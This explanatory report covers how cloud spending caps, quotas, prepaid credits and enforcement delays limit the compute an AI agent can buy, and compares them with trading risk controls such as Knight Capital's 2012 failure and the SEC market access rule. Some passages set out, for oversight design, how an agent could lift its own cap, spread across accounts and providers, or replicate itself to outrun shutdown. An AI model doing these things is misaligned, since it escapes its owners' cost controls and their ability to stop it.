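# Cloud spending limits, prepaid credits and provider quotas as caps on the computing an AI agent can buy

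## How computing is rented and who can limit a buyer

Cloud providers rent out computing power over the internet. Customers can limit their own use to avoid surprise bills. Providers impose other limits through quotas (maximum quantities, such as the number of processors a customer can run at once in one region), demands for payment in advance, and checks on who is opening an account. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, have begun to rent computing too. An agent that needs more computing power, or compute, usually has to buy it from one of these providers, so limits meant to control bills and fraud might also cap how much it can acquire.

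*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard description of the business, says that a customer can obtain capacity "automatically without requiring human interaction with each service provider" and that the supply will "often appear to be unlimited" to the customer. It appears unlimited because most customers never ask for enough to reach its limits.

### What is for sale, and when the buyer pays

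An agent can rent a virtual server, priced by running time, and install any software on it, including another copy of itself or an AI model with downloadable weights. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, measures the size of these servers in virtual processors, or vCPUs. An agent can also buy calls to a model that runs on the seller's hardware. It sends text to the model, receives answers and pays by the token, a fragment of a word, but has no control over the hardware. Or it can buy a complete service, such as a managed database or web hosting, that includes the computing.

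Each of these purchases requires an account, a way to pay and an API token, the credential a program sends with its requests. People used to set these up by hand. In April, the web infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026) announced that agents could open accounts, start subscriptions and buy domain names on their users' behalf. A person still has to accept the terms of service, and the payments company Stripe attests to that person's identity.

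Customers buy prepaid credits in advance and draw them down as they use computing. Under postpaid billing, customers pay after use, so the provider is in effect lending to them until they settle the bill. According to Google Cloud's *Find out your Cloud Billing account type and charging cycle*, every self-serve account gets postpaid billing, and prepayment covers only calls to Google's Gemini models. New accounts for OpenAI's hosted models also prepay, according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*.

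Postpaid customers get little credit at first. Google gives a new account a payment threshold, for example $100, and charges the customer's card on the first of each month and whenever the unpaid balance reaches the threshold. The machines keep running after the charge, so the threshold doesn't limit spending. If the account is in good standing, Google Cloud then raises the threshold, sometimes several times, without notifying the customer. Bigger customers can ask for monthly invoices. The minimum requirements in Google's *Apply for an Invoiced Billing Account* are a year as a registered business and spending of either $3,500 a month for three months or $40,000 over twelve months. With 30 days to pay, a customer that uses $10,000 of computing a month will owe a little over $20,000 by the time the first invoice is due.

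Auto-recharge, a setting that buys more credits whenever the balance falls below a chosen level, makes the two kinds of billing less distinct. OpenAI turns it on by default during setup. If a prepaid account has auto-recharge on and no monthly cap on recharges, spending can continue until the card fails or another limit stops it.

### One purchase, from sign-up to server

When an agent tries to rent a server and call a hosted model from it, a seller can refuse the agent at six points.

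A buyer must first open an account. AWS asks for contact details and a payment method, places a small hold on the card for three to five days to confirm it is valid, and sends a code to a phone. Activation usually takes minutes but can take 24 hours, and AWS tells customers whose activation stalls to check for emails asking for more information. The provider runs these checks to avoid losing money to customers who sign up with a false name and an invalid card. The checks also give some protection to the owners of stolen cards.

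If the account is prepaid, the seller next checks the credit balance. On Google's hosted-model service, every API key on the billing account stops working when the balance reaches zero, according to Google's *Billing*. The customer decides how much to pay in, up to the provider's maximum. The seller therefore runs little risk of an unpaid bill, and the buyer risks only the deposit.

The server then has to fit within the quota. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, AWS sets default quotas for each region when a customer opens an account, and a launch that would exceed them fails. The customer can use less or ask for an increase. Hosted models have similar rate limits, which cap requests and tokens per minute. Providers presumably set quotas mainly for their own benefit, since quotas share out hardware and keep unproven customers from quickly running up large debts. Quotas also help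 customers whose software runs out of control.

Either the provider or the customer can set a spending limit, and OpenAI returns different error codes for the two kinds. One code means that the customer has used up the limit OpenAI assigned to it. Others mean that it has reached a limit its own administrators set for the whole organisation or for a single project, and a separate code means that its credits have run out. The assigned limit protects OpenAI, while the administrators' limits protect the customer, who can raise or remove them. All of these are hard caps, meaning that the provider stops further use. A budget alert is only a message that spending has passed a threshold and does not stop further use. Amazon and Google added customer-set hard caps for some of their cloud services in 2026.

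A provider can review an account for fraud at any time and decides whether to suspend it. This protects the provider's revenue and the owners of stolen cards. Even large customers can be suspended. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter, relayed a report that Google Cloud had suspended Railway, a hosting company spending at least $10 million a year there, without a phone call. Whatever the reason for that suspension, a provider could also suspend an account used by an agent.

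The last limit is the supply of hardware. A launch can pass every other check and still fail because AWS has no free machines of that type in that zone. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InsufficientInstanceCapacity errors* advises waiting, asking for less, or trying another zone or machine type. Nobody sets this limit, and it doesn't protect anyone's money. It changes with the market, and in late November 2026 it seemed to be loosening for AI chips, judging by The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

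### Why the stop comes late

A provider can check a quota before the customer spends anything, because it knows how many vCPUs an account has running and can compare that number with the quota when a request arrives. Balances and spending limits are harder to check because they depend on a sum of money that the provider calculates afterwards. Each system first meters what the customer used. The provider's billing system must then collect those records, price them and add them up before it can compare the total with the limit and order a stop. Google Cloud attributes this lag to the "complexity of our billing and processing systems".

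The enforcement delay, the time between reaching a limit and the stop, varies widely. AWS updates the figures behind its budget alerts up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Google states a processing delay of up to around 10 minutes for caps on hosted-model projects. A provider can shorten the delay by using less accurate figures. For some services, the caps described in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* use estimated costs at list price, ignoring discounts, because the estimates are available sooner than the true costs.

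Whatever the customer spends beyond the limit in the meantime is the overshoot:

overshoot = (rate of spending × enforcement delay) + cost of work already in progress

Work in progress must be counted separately because providers generally let it finish. When one of Google Cloud's caps takes effect, it blocks new requests, but requests already running finish and the customer pays for them. Long agent sessions and batch jobs can therefore overrun a cap by more than the delay alone would cause. Google's caps also leave persistent resources such as rented servers running, so charges continue until somebody switches them off.

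In a hypothetical example, a vCPU costs 5 cents an hour, the customer's cap is $100 a month, the enforcement delay is 10 hours, and the work in progress when the stop comes is worth $10. With a quota of 100 vCPUs, the customer can spend at most $5 an hour, so the overshoot is at most $60. With a quota of 10,000 vCPUs, the customer can spend up to $500 an hour. At that rate, the customer passes the cap in 12 minutes, and the overshoot can reach $5,010, about fifty times the cap.

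Raising the cap to $1,000 would not change that overshoot, because the formula doesn't include the cap. Cutting the delay to 10 minutes would reduce the overshoot to about $93. A smaller quota would also reduce it, by limiting the rate of spending. AWS sets quotas by region, so a buyer's total limit is the sum across regions. Quotas of 100 vCPUs in each of 20 regions allow the same spending as a quota of 2,000 in one.

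A customer with a fixed sum to spend can also use the formula to choose the cap, by subtracting the largest possible overshoot from the money available. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* also recommends setting the budget below the available funds, but doesn't include the calculation.

Prepayment reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI warns customers not to treat the prepaid balance as "an instantaneous spending cutoff", and it deducts any negative balance from the next purchase. In *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a software engineer reported that an automated agent had gone $563.88 past a $5 balance. This is one customer's story, and it is odd because the engineer also says that OpenAI's system was refusing requests at the time. A delay in recording earlier use might explain both the debt and the refusals.

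### How far the limits reach together

Every limit so far applies to one account, or to part of one. A buyer can hold several accounts with one provider, and can go to several providers. The most that the sellers would let it buy is its total reach:

total reach = the sum, over all providers, of (tightest limit on one account × number of accounts)

Comparing limits requires a common unit, such as dollars a month. A quota of 100 vCPUs, at 5 cents per vCPU per hour, allows $3,600 of computing over a 30-day month. If the same provider also imposes a spending limit of $2,000 a month, the spending limit is tighter. If a second provider's tightest limit is $500 a month, a buyer with one account at each can spend $2,500 a month. A buyer with ten accounts at the first provider and four at the second can spend $22,000 a month without exceeding the limits on any account.

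Quotas, prepaid balances and spending limits restrict only how much each account can buy, and that amount can rise as the customer builds a good record. A paying customer of Google's hosted models starts with a cap of $250 a month. The cap rises to $2,000 after the customer has paid $100 and waited three days, and to at least $20,000 after paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days.

Sign-up checks limit the number of accounts a buyer can open. Google adds up spending across all projects on a billing account, so a buyer can't get around a limit by splitting work into many projects and needs another account. At AWS, a phone number that already belongs to another account may fail verification, which makes each extra account slightly harder to open. Some sellers are making accounts easier to open. Cloudflare, for example, now offers temporary accounts on which any agent can put a program online in seconds.

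Nobody controls how many providers an agent uses, so a limit at each provider doesn't cap its total spending. Stripe's default budget for an agent buying through its system with Cloudflare is $100 a month for any one provider, so an agent that used twenty providers could spend $2,000 a month without exceeding the budget at any of them. Trading firms work under limits with a similar purpose. A trader must post margin (collateral in proportion to its positions), and the firm that guarantees its settlement sets a clearing limit on the exposure it will accept.

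Total reach is an upper bound, because the buyer also needs the money or credit and the machines must be available. The formula does not cover computing that an agent takes without buying it.

### Whose account, whose money

An agent can spend on its owner's account, or it can buy with money and accounts of its own. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. At its Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can end the agent's work by shutting down the process or revoking its credentials. At Level 2, the agent holds and spends its own funds, perhaps in a cryptocurrency wallet, and its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs. Those costs are model calls, outside tools, cloud machines, transaction fees and waste from failed attempts. In this report, a self-funded agent is one that pays for its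 own computing from money it controls, whether or not it breaks even. An agent spending a gift faces the same checks when it buys computing as one spending its earnings, until the gift runs out.

When an agent spends on its owner's account, limits set by the owner restrain it only if it cannot change them. Google Cloud lets programs with the right permission manage spend caps through an API, so an owner who gives an agent broad enough credentials also lets it lift its own cap. The owner also pays for any spending above the cap.

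A self-funded agent is itself the customer, so it chooses any customer-set limits, and these drop out of the "tightest limit" in the formula for total reach. The agent is still constrained by its money, provider-set limits and checks on new accounts. Qu and colleagues see the account and the host as the choke point, because shutting down the one instance a Level 2 agent runs on can disable it, however much money it has. Their Level 3 agent gets past this by starting new copies of itself faster than others can take them down. This raises the number of accounts and the number of providers in the formula, neither of which is restricted by spending limits.

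When an agent uses its owner's account, the limits work if they stop it before it has cost more than the owner meant to risk. A self-funded agent can buy from several providers, each of which counts only what it sells, so provider-set limits and account checks may not cap the agent's total purchases.

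## The trading comparison: Knight Capital and the market access rule

Trading firms have worked under similar limits for much longer than AI agents have. A trading program can commit its owner to billions of dollars within minutes, and if the owner can't pay, its broker or clearing firm may have to. Brokers and clearing firms therefore cap what a trader can do, and US regulators require them to. Knight Capital, a US broker whose software ran out of control on 1 August 2012, is the standard example of what happens without these caps.

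### Forty-five minutes of unwanted trades

Trades by Knight and its customers made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The figures for that day come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight's order router, the program that sent its orders to exchanges, received 212 small orders from retail investors and sent out millions. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion in the other 74. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

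The fault was in old code in the router, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to market. An early version of this function, called Power Peg, had a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, and in 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for retail orders, which reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On that server the retail orders turned on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

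Knight had some warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw the positions growing. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the problem while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

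According to the SEC, Knight checked orders for errors at earlier stages but had too few checks at the router, the last program orders passed through before reaching the market. It didn't compare the number of orders leaving the router with the number going in. It capped the prices of orders, but the cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212.

Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the 33 Account, the internal account where the unexplained trades collected. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed that limit in less than a second, and it ended at more than 3,000 times the limit. The orders continued because Knight hadn't connected the limit to the system that sent them. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, fell behind when volume was high, and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. The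 tool didn't send automatic alerts either, which made the $2 million limit weaker than a cloud customer's budget alert. Knight had built a stronger control for some strategies in one trading group, an automatic shutdown when losses passed a limit.

Knight lost only about 7% of the value of the position it had built up, because it could sell the shares it had bought and buy back the ones it had sold. A customer that overspends on computing can't recover money this way, since nobody buys back machine time a program has already used.

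### What Rule 15c3-5 asks of a broker

The SEC had adopted a rule against this, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), in November 2010, and it had been fully in force for eight months when Knight's router failed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule came out of a worry about brokers' customers more than about brokers like Knight. Only members can send orders to a stock exchange, so hedge funds and other customers trade under a broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for whatever they do. By 2010 some brokers were letting customers send orders straight to the exchange without any checks, a practice known as naked access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, illustrates the danger with an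 example. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The exposure is again the rate of spending multiplied by the enforcement delay, and the SEC chose to remove the delay.

Under the rule, a broker first sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading. The rule gives no figure or formula for either. The SEC expects the broker to look into the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, record why it chose the limit, and keep checking that it still fits.

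The broker's system must then check each order automatically before it reaches an exchange and reject any that would take the customer over the limit. Orders count toward the limit when the customer enters them. One commenter on the draft rule wanted to count only completed trades, which would have meant that the broker started blocking orders only after the customer had gone over the limit. The SEC refused because exposure builds up too quickly in electronic markets. The SEC does let brokers discount orders that probably won't trade, as long as they keep testing the model behind the discount. The broker must also check separately for likely mistakes, such as duplicate orders or orders far from the current price.

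A customer's limit has to cover all the exchanges the broker connects it to. In the SEC's example, a customer has a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges. The broker can set a limit of $200,000 at each one, but it must assume that the customer has used up its limit at the other four, so it can't move an unused part from one exchange to another. This caps the total at $1 million without requiring the broker to combine data from five exchanges in real time, but it will sometimes block a customer that is well below $1 million overall.

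These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only the broker's own staff can change a limit. The broker can buy the software from another company, but only one that is independent of the customer. The SEC reasoned that a customer in charge of the controls would be "policing itself". A broker can hand over some checks, such as those that require knowledge of the final investor, to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it can't hand over the credit limit.

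Every year the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's experience suggests that a broker can easily complete both steps without learning much about its controls. In its first assessment, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of its trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data, and Knight fixed that desk's system without looking for similar gaps elsewhere. Because of a drafting error, the chief executive certified in March 2012 only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

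The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory body that supervises US brokers. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists failings that its examiners still find in brokers' market access controls, but not how common they are. Some brokers set limits that are unreasonable for their business. Some raise a customer's limit during the day without anyone's approval, or don't lower it afterwards. Others use several separate control systems without ever reviewing them together, let an exchange choose their limits, or can't show that they did the yearly review.

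FINRA's examples of good practice include "hard" blocks, which reject a bond order, and written procedures for "soft" blocks, which hold an order until an employee releases it and records why. FINRA also wants brokers to test whether their hard blocks trigger. By this account, having an automatic block is only part of compliance. A block that works as programmed can still let too much through if someone set the limit too high, or raised it temporarily and forgot to lower it.

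### Margin, and the clearing firm's limit

Rule 15c3-5 covers shares, options, bonds and other securities. In futures markets, where traders agree a price now for something to be delivered or settled later, similar checks work alongside margin. Initial margin is the deposit a trader must make to open a position. Maintenance margin is the minimum balance the trader must then keep in the account. If the balance falls below that minimum, the trader must top it back up to the initial level, according to CME Group, the US futures exchange operator.

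The margin on CME's one-ounce gold contract, for example, used to be a flat $240. In January 2026, CME Clearing's *Performance Bond Requirements* (2026) changed it to 5% of the contract's value, for both initial and maintenance margin on standard accounts. Gold had just reached $4,568 an ounce, according to Finance Magnates' *Silver and Gold Price Surges Force CME to Change How It Calculates Precious Metal Margins*, so the margin at that price was $228.40 per contract. A trader with $22,840 could buy 100 contracts and control $456,800 of gold.

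Suppose the price then falls by 2%. The trader loses $9,136 and has $13,704 left, but 100 contracts now require about $22,383. The trader must pay in another $8,679 or cut the position to 61 contracts. If the price rises by 2% instead, the trader gains $9,136, has $31,976, and can hold 137 contracts. The trader's limit has then risen by more than a third without anyone having to approve the increase.

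The clearing house, which guarantees the trades on an exchange, can also raise margin requirements for everyone at once. Exchanges usually do this when prices become volatile, according to Reuters' *CME changes margin-setting methodology for precious metals* (2026). Soon after an increase announced on 31 January, CME raised the initial margin on its 100-ounce gold contract again, from 8% to 9%, according to Angel One's *CME Group Hikes Margins on Key Precious Metals Contracts*. At 9%, the $22,840 in the example would have covered the margin on only 55 of the one-ounce contracts.

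A clearing firm stands between the trader and the clearing house, and has to pay if the trader doesn't. A US futures regulation (text on FindLaw) requires these firms to set a limit for every customer account, based on position size, order size, margin or something similar. The firm must automatically screen electronic orders against the limit, as CME Clearing told its members in *CFTC Regulation 1.73* (2012), when the regulation was new.

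On CME's platform, the clearing firm chooses the limit and the exchange enforces it. A new trading firm starts with a limit of zero and can't trade until its clearing firm raises it to at least $500,000, according to CME Group's *CME Globex Credit Controls (GC2)*. The clearing firm also chooses whether the exchange will send an email, block new orders, or cancel orders still waiting to trade if the trading firm exceeds its limit.

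The exchange measures exposure in margin. In an example from CME Group's *Globex Credit Controls*, an order for 500 five-year Treasury futures, at $1,300 of margin each, uses $650,000 of the limit even before it trades. If the clearing firm has set the limit at $1 million, the exchange will reject a second order of the same size, because the remaining $350,000 covers only 269 contracts. A trader that has used up the limit can still cancel orders, or place orders in the opposite direction to reduce its position. If the clearing house raises the margin rate, the same $1 million covers fewer contracts.

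There is also an emergency stop, the Kill Switch described in CME Group's *Risk Management Services*. It lets the clearing firm, the trading firm or CME itself immediately block all of a trader's new orders and cancel all its waiting ones. Somebody still has to decide to use it, and Knight had no written rules for when to take a system off the market.

### Six questions for any limit

These cases suggest six questions that also apply to the limits on a cloud account. The table gives the answers for a trading firm that is a client of a broker or clearing firm.

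| Question | Broker's pre-trade credit limit | Margin | Clearing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it? | The broker | The clearing house sets the minimum | The clearing firm |
| Who bears the loss if it fails? | The broker, once the client's money runs out | The clearing firm, then the clearing house | The clearing firm |
| Does it act before or after the spending? | Before each order | Before a position opens, then again after losses | Before most orders |
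| Who can raise it? | The broker's staff | The trader, by depositing more money | The clearing firm's staff |
| Does it add up exposure across accounts and sellers? | Across exchanges, but only for trades through that broker | Only for positions at that clearing firm | Only for trades that the clearing firm guarantees |
| Does it still bind a client that keeps paying or winning? | Until the broker raises it | Less and less, as the client's money grows | Until the clearing firm raises it |

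The trading limits do well on the first two questions. The firm that sets a client's limit will usually have to pay if the limit is too high, so it has a good reason to be careful. This reasoning doesn't fully cover Knight, which traded through its own connection to the market and so set its own limits. The SEC wouldn't let a customer do that, but a broker trading for its own account more or less does, and the regulator may not act until long afterwards. The SEC's order against Knight came fourteen months after the loss, and the penalty was less than 3% of the amount lost.

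Knight's trading also harmed other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of the trades during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. A broker that sets a limit only to protect its own money has little reason to consider the harm to others.

The pre-trade checks are strong on timing, though CME's have gaps. According to CME Group's *CME Globex Credit Controls*, the exchange applies the limit to mass quotes (batches of buy and sell prices that a trader submits together) only after a trade has happened. It also resets each trader's running total of completed trades to zero every afternoon, so a trader could buy up to the limit on Monday, keep the position, and buy up to the limit again on Tuesday. The clearing firm then has to rely on margin and its own monitoring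 to control the total position.

The people allowed to raise a limit can do it easily. A clearing firm can change a client's limit on CME's platform in real time, and FINRA's findings suggest that some brokers change their clients' limits without much thought. Clearing firms and brokers earn money from their clients' trading, so they will probably give a good client a higher limit if it asks.

The fifth answer is the weakest. Rule 15c3-5 makes a broker add up a client's orders across exchanges, but it doesn't make the broker count orders the client places through other brokers. A client with a $1 million limit at each of three brokers can take on $3 million of exposure without breaching any of them. Each broker should learn something about the client's overall finances when it sets the limit, but it doesn't see the other two brokers' orders as they happen. Clearing firms on CME's platform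 have the same problem, since each has access only to the trading firms it guarantees.

Brokers and exchanges must report every order and trade in US shares and listed options to a database called the consolidated audit trail, which gives US regulators the information they need to see trading across brokers. Investigators can use it to reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't block orders or trades. Brokers have until the third day after a trade to correct errors in their reports.

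Margin hardly holds back a client that keeps winning, because the limit rises with the client's money. In the gold example, the trader went from 100 contracts to 137 after one good day. Credit and clearing limits are fixed sums and will stop a winning client for a while. But brokers set them based on the client's finances, and a client with more money can reasonably ask for a higher limit. Margin, credit limits and clearing limits are all meant to stop a trader from losing money it doesn't have. A trading firm that makes steady profits and leaves them in its accounts can keep growing under all three.

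## Limits the customer sets: the caps Amazon and Google introduced in 2026

Customers set the amount of the spending caps that Amazon and Google introduced in 2026, and can lift the caps themselves, usually in a few clicks. By contrast, a broker sets its client's credit limit, and only the broker's staff can raise it. A cap the customer sets can still protect them if their AI agent runs out of control, as long as the agent can't lift it too.

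### What customers had before

Until 2026, most Amazon and Google cloud customers who wanted a cap on their bill had to build it themselves. In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) reports hearing from people who won't use AWS for personal projects because a runaway service might bankrupt them.

Both companies sent budget alerts. AWS also offered budget actions, which stop particular servers and databases when spending passes a threshold, or apply a policy that denies new launches. The customer can let an action run automatically or require approval first, according to *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, advice from the US consultancy Convective. But budget actions rely on the same delayed spending figures as the alerts, and storage and networking charges can continue after the servers stop.

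In August 2025, before Google introduced caps, a billing error charged developers for images they had never generated with its Gemini models, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. One developer reported more than $70,000 in charges. Another deleted all their API keys and still saw the bill rise by $200 in 20 minutes. Google promised refunds, but some developers were still waiting months later. PPC Land argues that a cap of, say, $100 would have stopped the bills from escalating. It would presumably also have stopped the developers' programs, even though the programs hadn't caused the charges.

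Microsoft's cloud, Azure, did have a hard cap, but only for accounts that come with free credit. According to Microsoft's *Azure spending limit*, the limit is on from the start for free accounts and for subscriptions that include credit over several months. It equals the credit ($200 for a free account), and the customer can't change the amount. When the credit runs out, Azure shuts down the customer's virtual machines and makes stored data read-only. Customers who want to spend more must remove the limit, which leaves them with no ceiling. Azure doesn't offer the limit to customers who pay as they go or have a spending commitment.

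These rules don't seem to have changed much. Under the terms of one Microsoft credit offer in August 2026, Azure would still disable the service for the rest of the month once the credit ran out, unless the customer had turned the limit off.

Azure now has a second kind of cap, for hosted models. Microsoft's *Cost controls overview (preview)* (2026) describes budgets, in dollars or tokens, that a customer can set for a project, a model, an agent or a single agent session on Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. Foundry keeps its own running total and checks it whenever a request arrives, rather than relying on the billing system, which lags by hours. The total tends to be slightly too high because it leaves out some discounts, so Foundry blocks requests a little early.

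Foundry blocks requests only once the budget has run out, so the request that exceeds the budget can still finish, and presumably so can any others that arrived at the same time. A broker's pre-trade check is similar, but it rejects an order that would take the client over the limit. Microsoft doesn't recommend the Foundry feature, which is in preview, for production systems.

### Google: one project and one service at a time

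Google started with Gemini in March 2026, letting developers set a monthly dollar limit on each project's use of the models. The announcement, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026), makes users responsible for any spending during the roughly ten-minute delay in enforcing the limit. The developer whose bill was growing by $200 every 20 minutes would have owed about $100 beyond the limit.

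Google released a preview of a broader version, for Google Cloud, in late July. In the announcement, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, Nambi (2026) promises that caps on AI services will take effect "within minutes". The general release came in the autumn (InfoQ, *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets*, 2026).

In Google Cloud, a project is a container for a group of resources with its own permissions. Each spend cap covers one service in one project, and only four services qualify. The Gemini API and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) provide hosted models, while Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions run a customer's code on demand. Customers can't set a spend cap on Compute Engine, which rents out virtual servers. An agent that has used up its Gemini cap could therefore keep renting servers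 if it has permission, and Google's budget tool would only send alerts.

Customers also have to add up the caps themselves. Capping each of the four services at $100 a month in five projects takes 20 caps, which together allow $2,000 a month plus whatever the other services cost. A sixth project would start without any caps.

Because Google's quick list-price estimates leave out discounts and credits, a cap can take effect well before the customer's bill reaches it. With a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap, a customer would lose the service after spending about $800. A customer still using free credits could lose it before paying anything. For services without a quick estimate, Google Cloud uses actual costs, which include discounts but typically take up to a day to arrive, and sometimes longer. Nambi's "within minutes" applies only to AI services, so the caps on Cloud Run may well act more slowly.

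Google bills the overshoot, including requests that were still running, and fixed commitments keep billing at their contracted rate. It doesn't delete anything.

The general release also changed how a cap ends. In July, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes*, a cap stayed in force until someone lifted it by hand. Now Google lifts it automatically at the start of each month and resets the count. This is convenient for a customer who wants the service back, but it weakens the cap against a program that nobody has fixed. One that reaches a $500 cap on 31 March can spend another $500 on 1 April, and $6,000 over a year.

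If a customer lifts a cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless someone also raises the amount. A person who lifts it to get through one busy afternoon may therefore have no cap until the month ends. Moving a project to another billing account deletes its caps, and if a cap has stopped a service, the service starts again.

Google doesn't officially offer the caps to customers who buy through a reseller, but G-gen, a Japanese reseller, tested one on such an account in late July. G-gen's *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (2026) reports that the firm received the alerts and that Google stopped the service at the limit, which is evidence from outside Google that the cap works. G-gen still advises such customers not to rely on caps in production, because Google could withdraw them without notice.

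### Amazon: a limit on everything in a project

Willison notes that AWS announced its spend limits on 16 September 2026, along with a simpler way to sign up. AWS says that a project in this version of AWS contains an AWS account and the settings for sharing it. One limit therefore covers everything in the account, including rented servers. This makes the AWS limit more useful than Google's caps for restraining an agent that rents machines.

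The lowest limit a customer can set is $20 or a "conservative estimate" of likely spending, whichever is higher. AWS bases the estimate on spending in the previous month, spending so far this month, and whatever is running now. The minimum is meant to keep normal ups and downs in spending from pausing projects, but it is awkward for customers who set a limit after an unexpectedly large bill. If an agent ran up $3,000 by mistake in October, the lowest limit available in November may be $3,000. Stopping machines reduces only the part of the estimate that comes from what is running now.

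AWS sends warnings when costs reach 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit, or when it expects the project to reach the limit within ten days. The customer can also turn on three controls that act earlier:

- About seven days before the project would reach its limit, AWS stops new resources from launching. Existing ones keep running, but an application that adds servers when it gets busy can't add any more.
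- About five days before, AWS pauses idle resources. An ordinary server counts as idle if, over the past 14 days, its processor use never reached 5% and it sent and received less than 5 MB a day.
- About four days before, AWS pauses the resources that cost the most, even if they are in use.

For a project with a $900 limit that spends a steady $40 a day, the three controls would take effect at about $620, $700 and $740, if the earlier ones didn't slow the spending. They give the customer several days to react.

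A runaway agent may not leave that much time. Suppose the same project has spent $400 when an agent starts servers that cost $100 an hour. The remaining $500 will last about five hours, though the project had been more than seven days from its limit. AWS describes spend limits as a type of AWS Budgets, the system behind its budget alerts. If spend limits use the same figures as the alerts, which can be up to 12 hours old, the project could be $700 over its limit before AWS notices.

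The customer might not have to pay that $700. AWS describes the limit as "the most you'll pay per month", whereas Google bills the overshoot. AWS's instructions for reactivating a paused project mention "usage that was not charged", which suggests that AWS absorbs the overshoot, at least at first. AWS includes this usage in the minimum for the new limit, so it may collect the money from customers who come back. If AWS writes off the rest, it has the same reason as a broker to stop projects quickly.

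The table shows how pausing affects different resources when AWS pauses a project's most expensive ones under the optional four-day control.

| Resource | What AWS does | What it means for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Rented server (EC2) | Saves copies of its disks, then deletes the server | Loses any fixed IP address, pays a little to store the copies, and must launch a new server from them |
| Database (RDS) | Stops it | Still pays for storage and backups; the database restarts after seven days, and AWS stops it again if the limit is still at risk |
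| Code that runs on demand (Lambda) | Disconnects the triggers that start it | Keeps the code but must reconnect the triggers |
| Reserved capacity for a hosted model (Bedrock) | Deletes the reservation | Loses any model the customer has fine-tuned on it, and must train it again |

The four-day control is therefore a bad choice for a customer with a fine-tuned model, who could lose work that cost more to produce than the cap would save.

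If the project reaches the limit itself, AWS stops all its resources and preserves its data. The September announcement describes the project as paused for that month, but AWS's instructions mention only one way to reactivate it, which is to raise the limit. If the customer does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. Owners who have stopped reading emails from AWS could lose data this way, and they are also the most likely to have left an agent running.

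Most customers probably can't use these limits yet. AWS says it is releasing the new version to a limited number of customers, and access doesn't seem to have widened by early December 2026. On 4 December, Convective still told readers that AWS doesn't sell a hard limit on an account. Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill*, a review published the same day of the billing changes at Amazon's annual cloud conference, doesn't mention a wider release.

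AWS announced new caps on hosted models at the conference. Its AI budgets can block an account from using Bedrock, the AWS service that sells calls to models from several companies. The block starts within minutes after the account reaches its limit, and the customer pays for any use before then. Budgets for individual users only send alerts. A separate product, Bedrock Gateway, lets administrators set dollar caps for particular users or departments and blocks their calls at the cap, according to a news report from Taipei, *AWS 推出全新 AI 控管功能 智慧模型路由助企業大砍半數成本* (何, 2026). Neither product covers rented servers.

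### Who can lift a cap, and what if it's the agent?

The table shows who can lift each cap and what happens afterwards.

| Limit | Who can lift or remove it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud spend cap | Anyone with the spend-cap permission for the project or its billing account | The cap is off until the next month, unless someone raises the amount |
| AWS spend limit | The project's owner | The limit disappears immediately, and AWS stops monitoring the project's costs |
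| Azure spending limit | The account administrator, if the account has a valid payment method | The account has no ceiling, either for that billing period or indefinitely |

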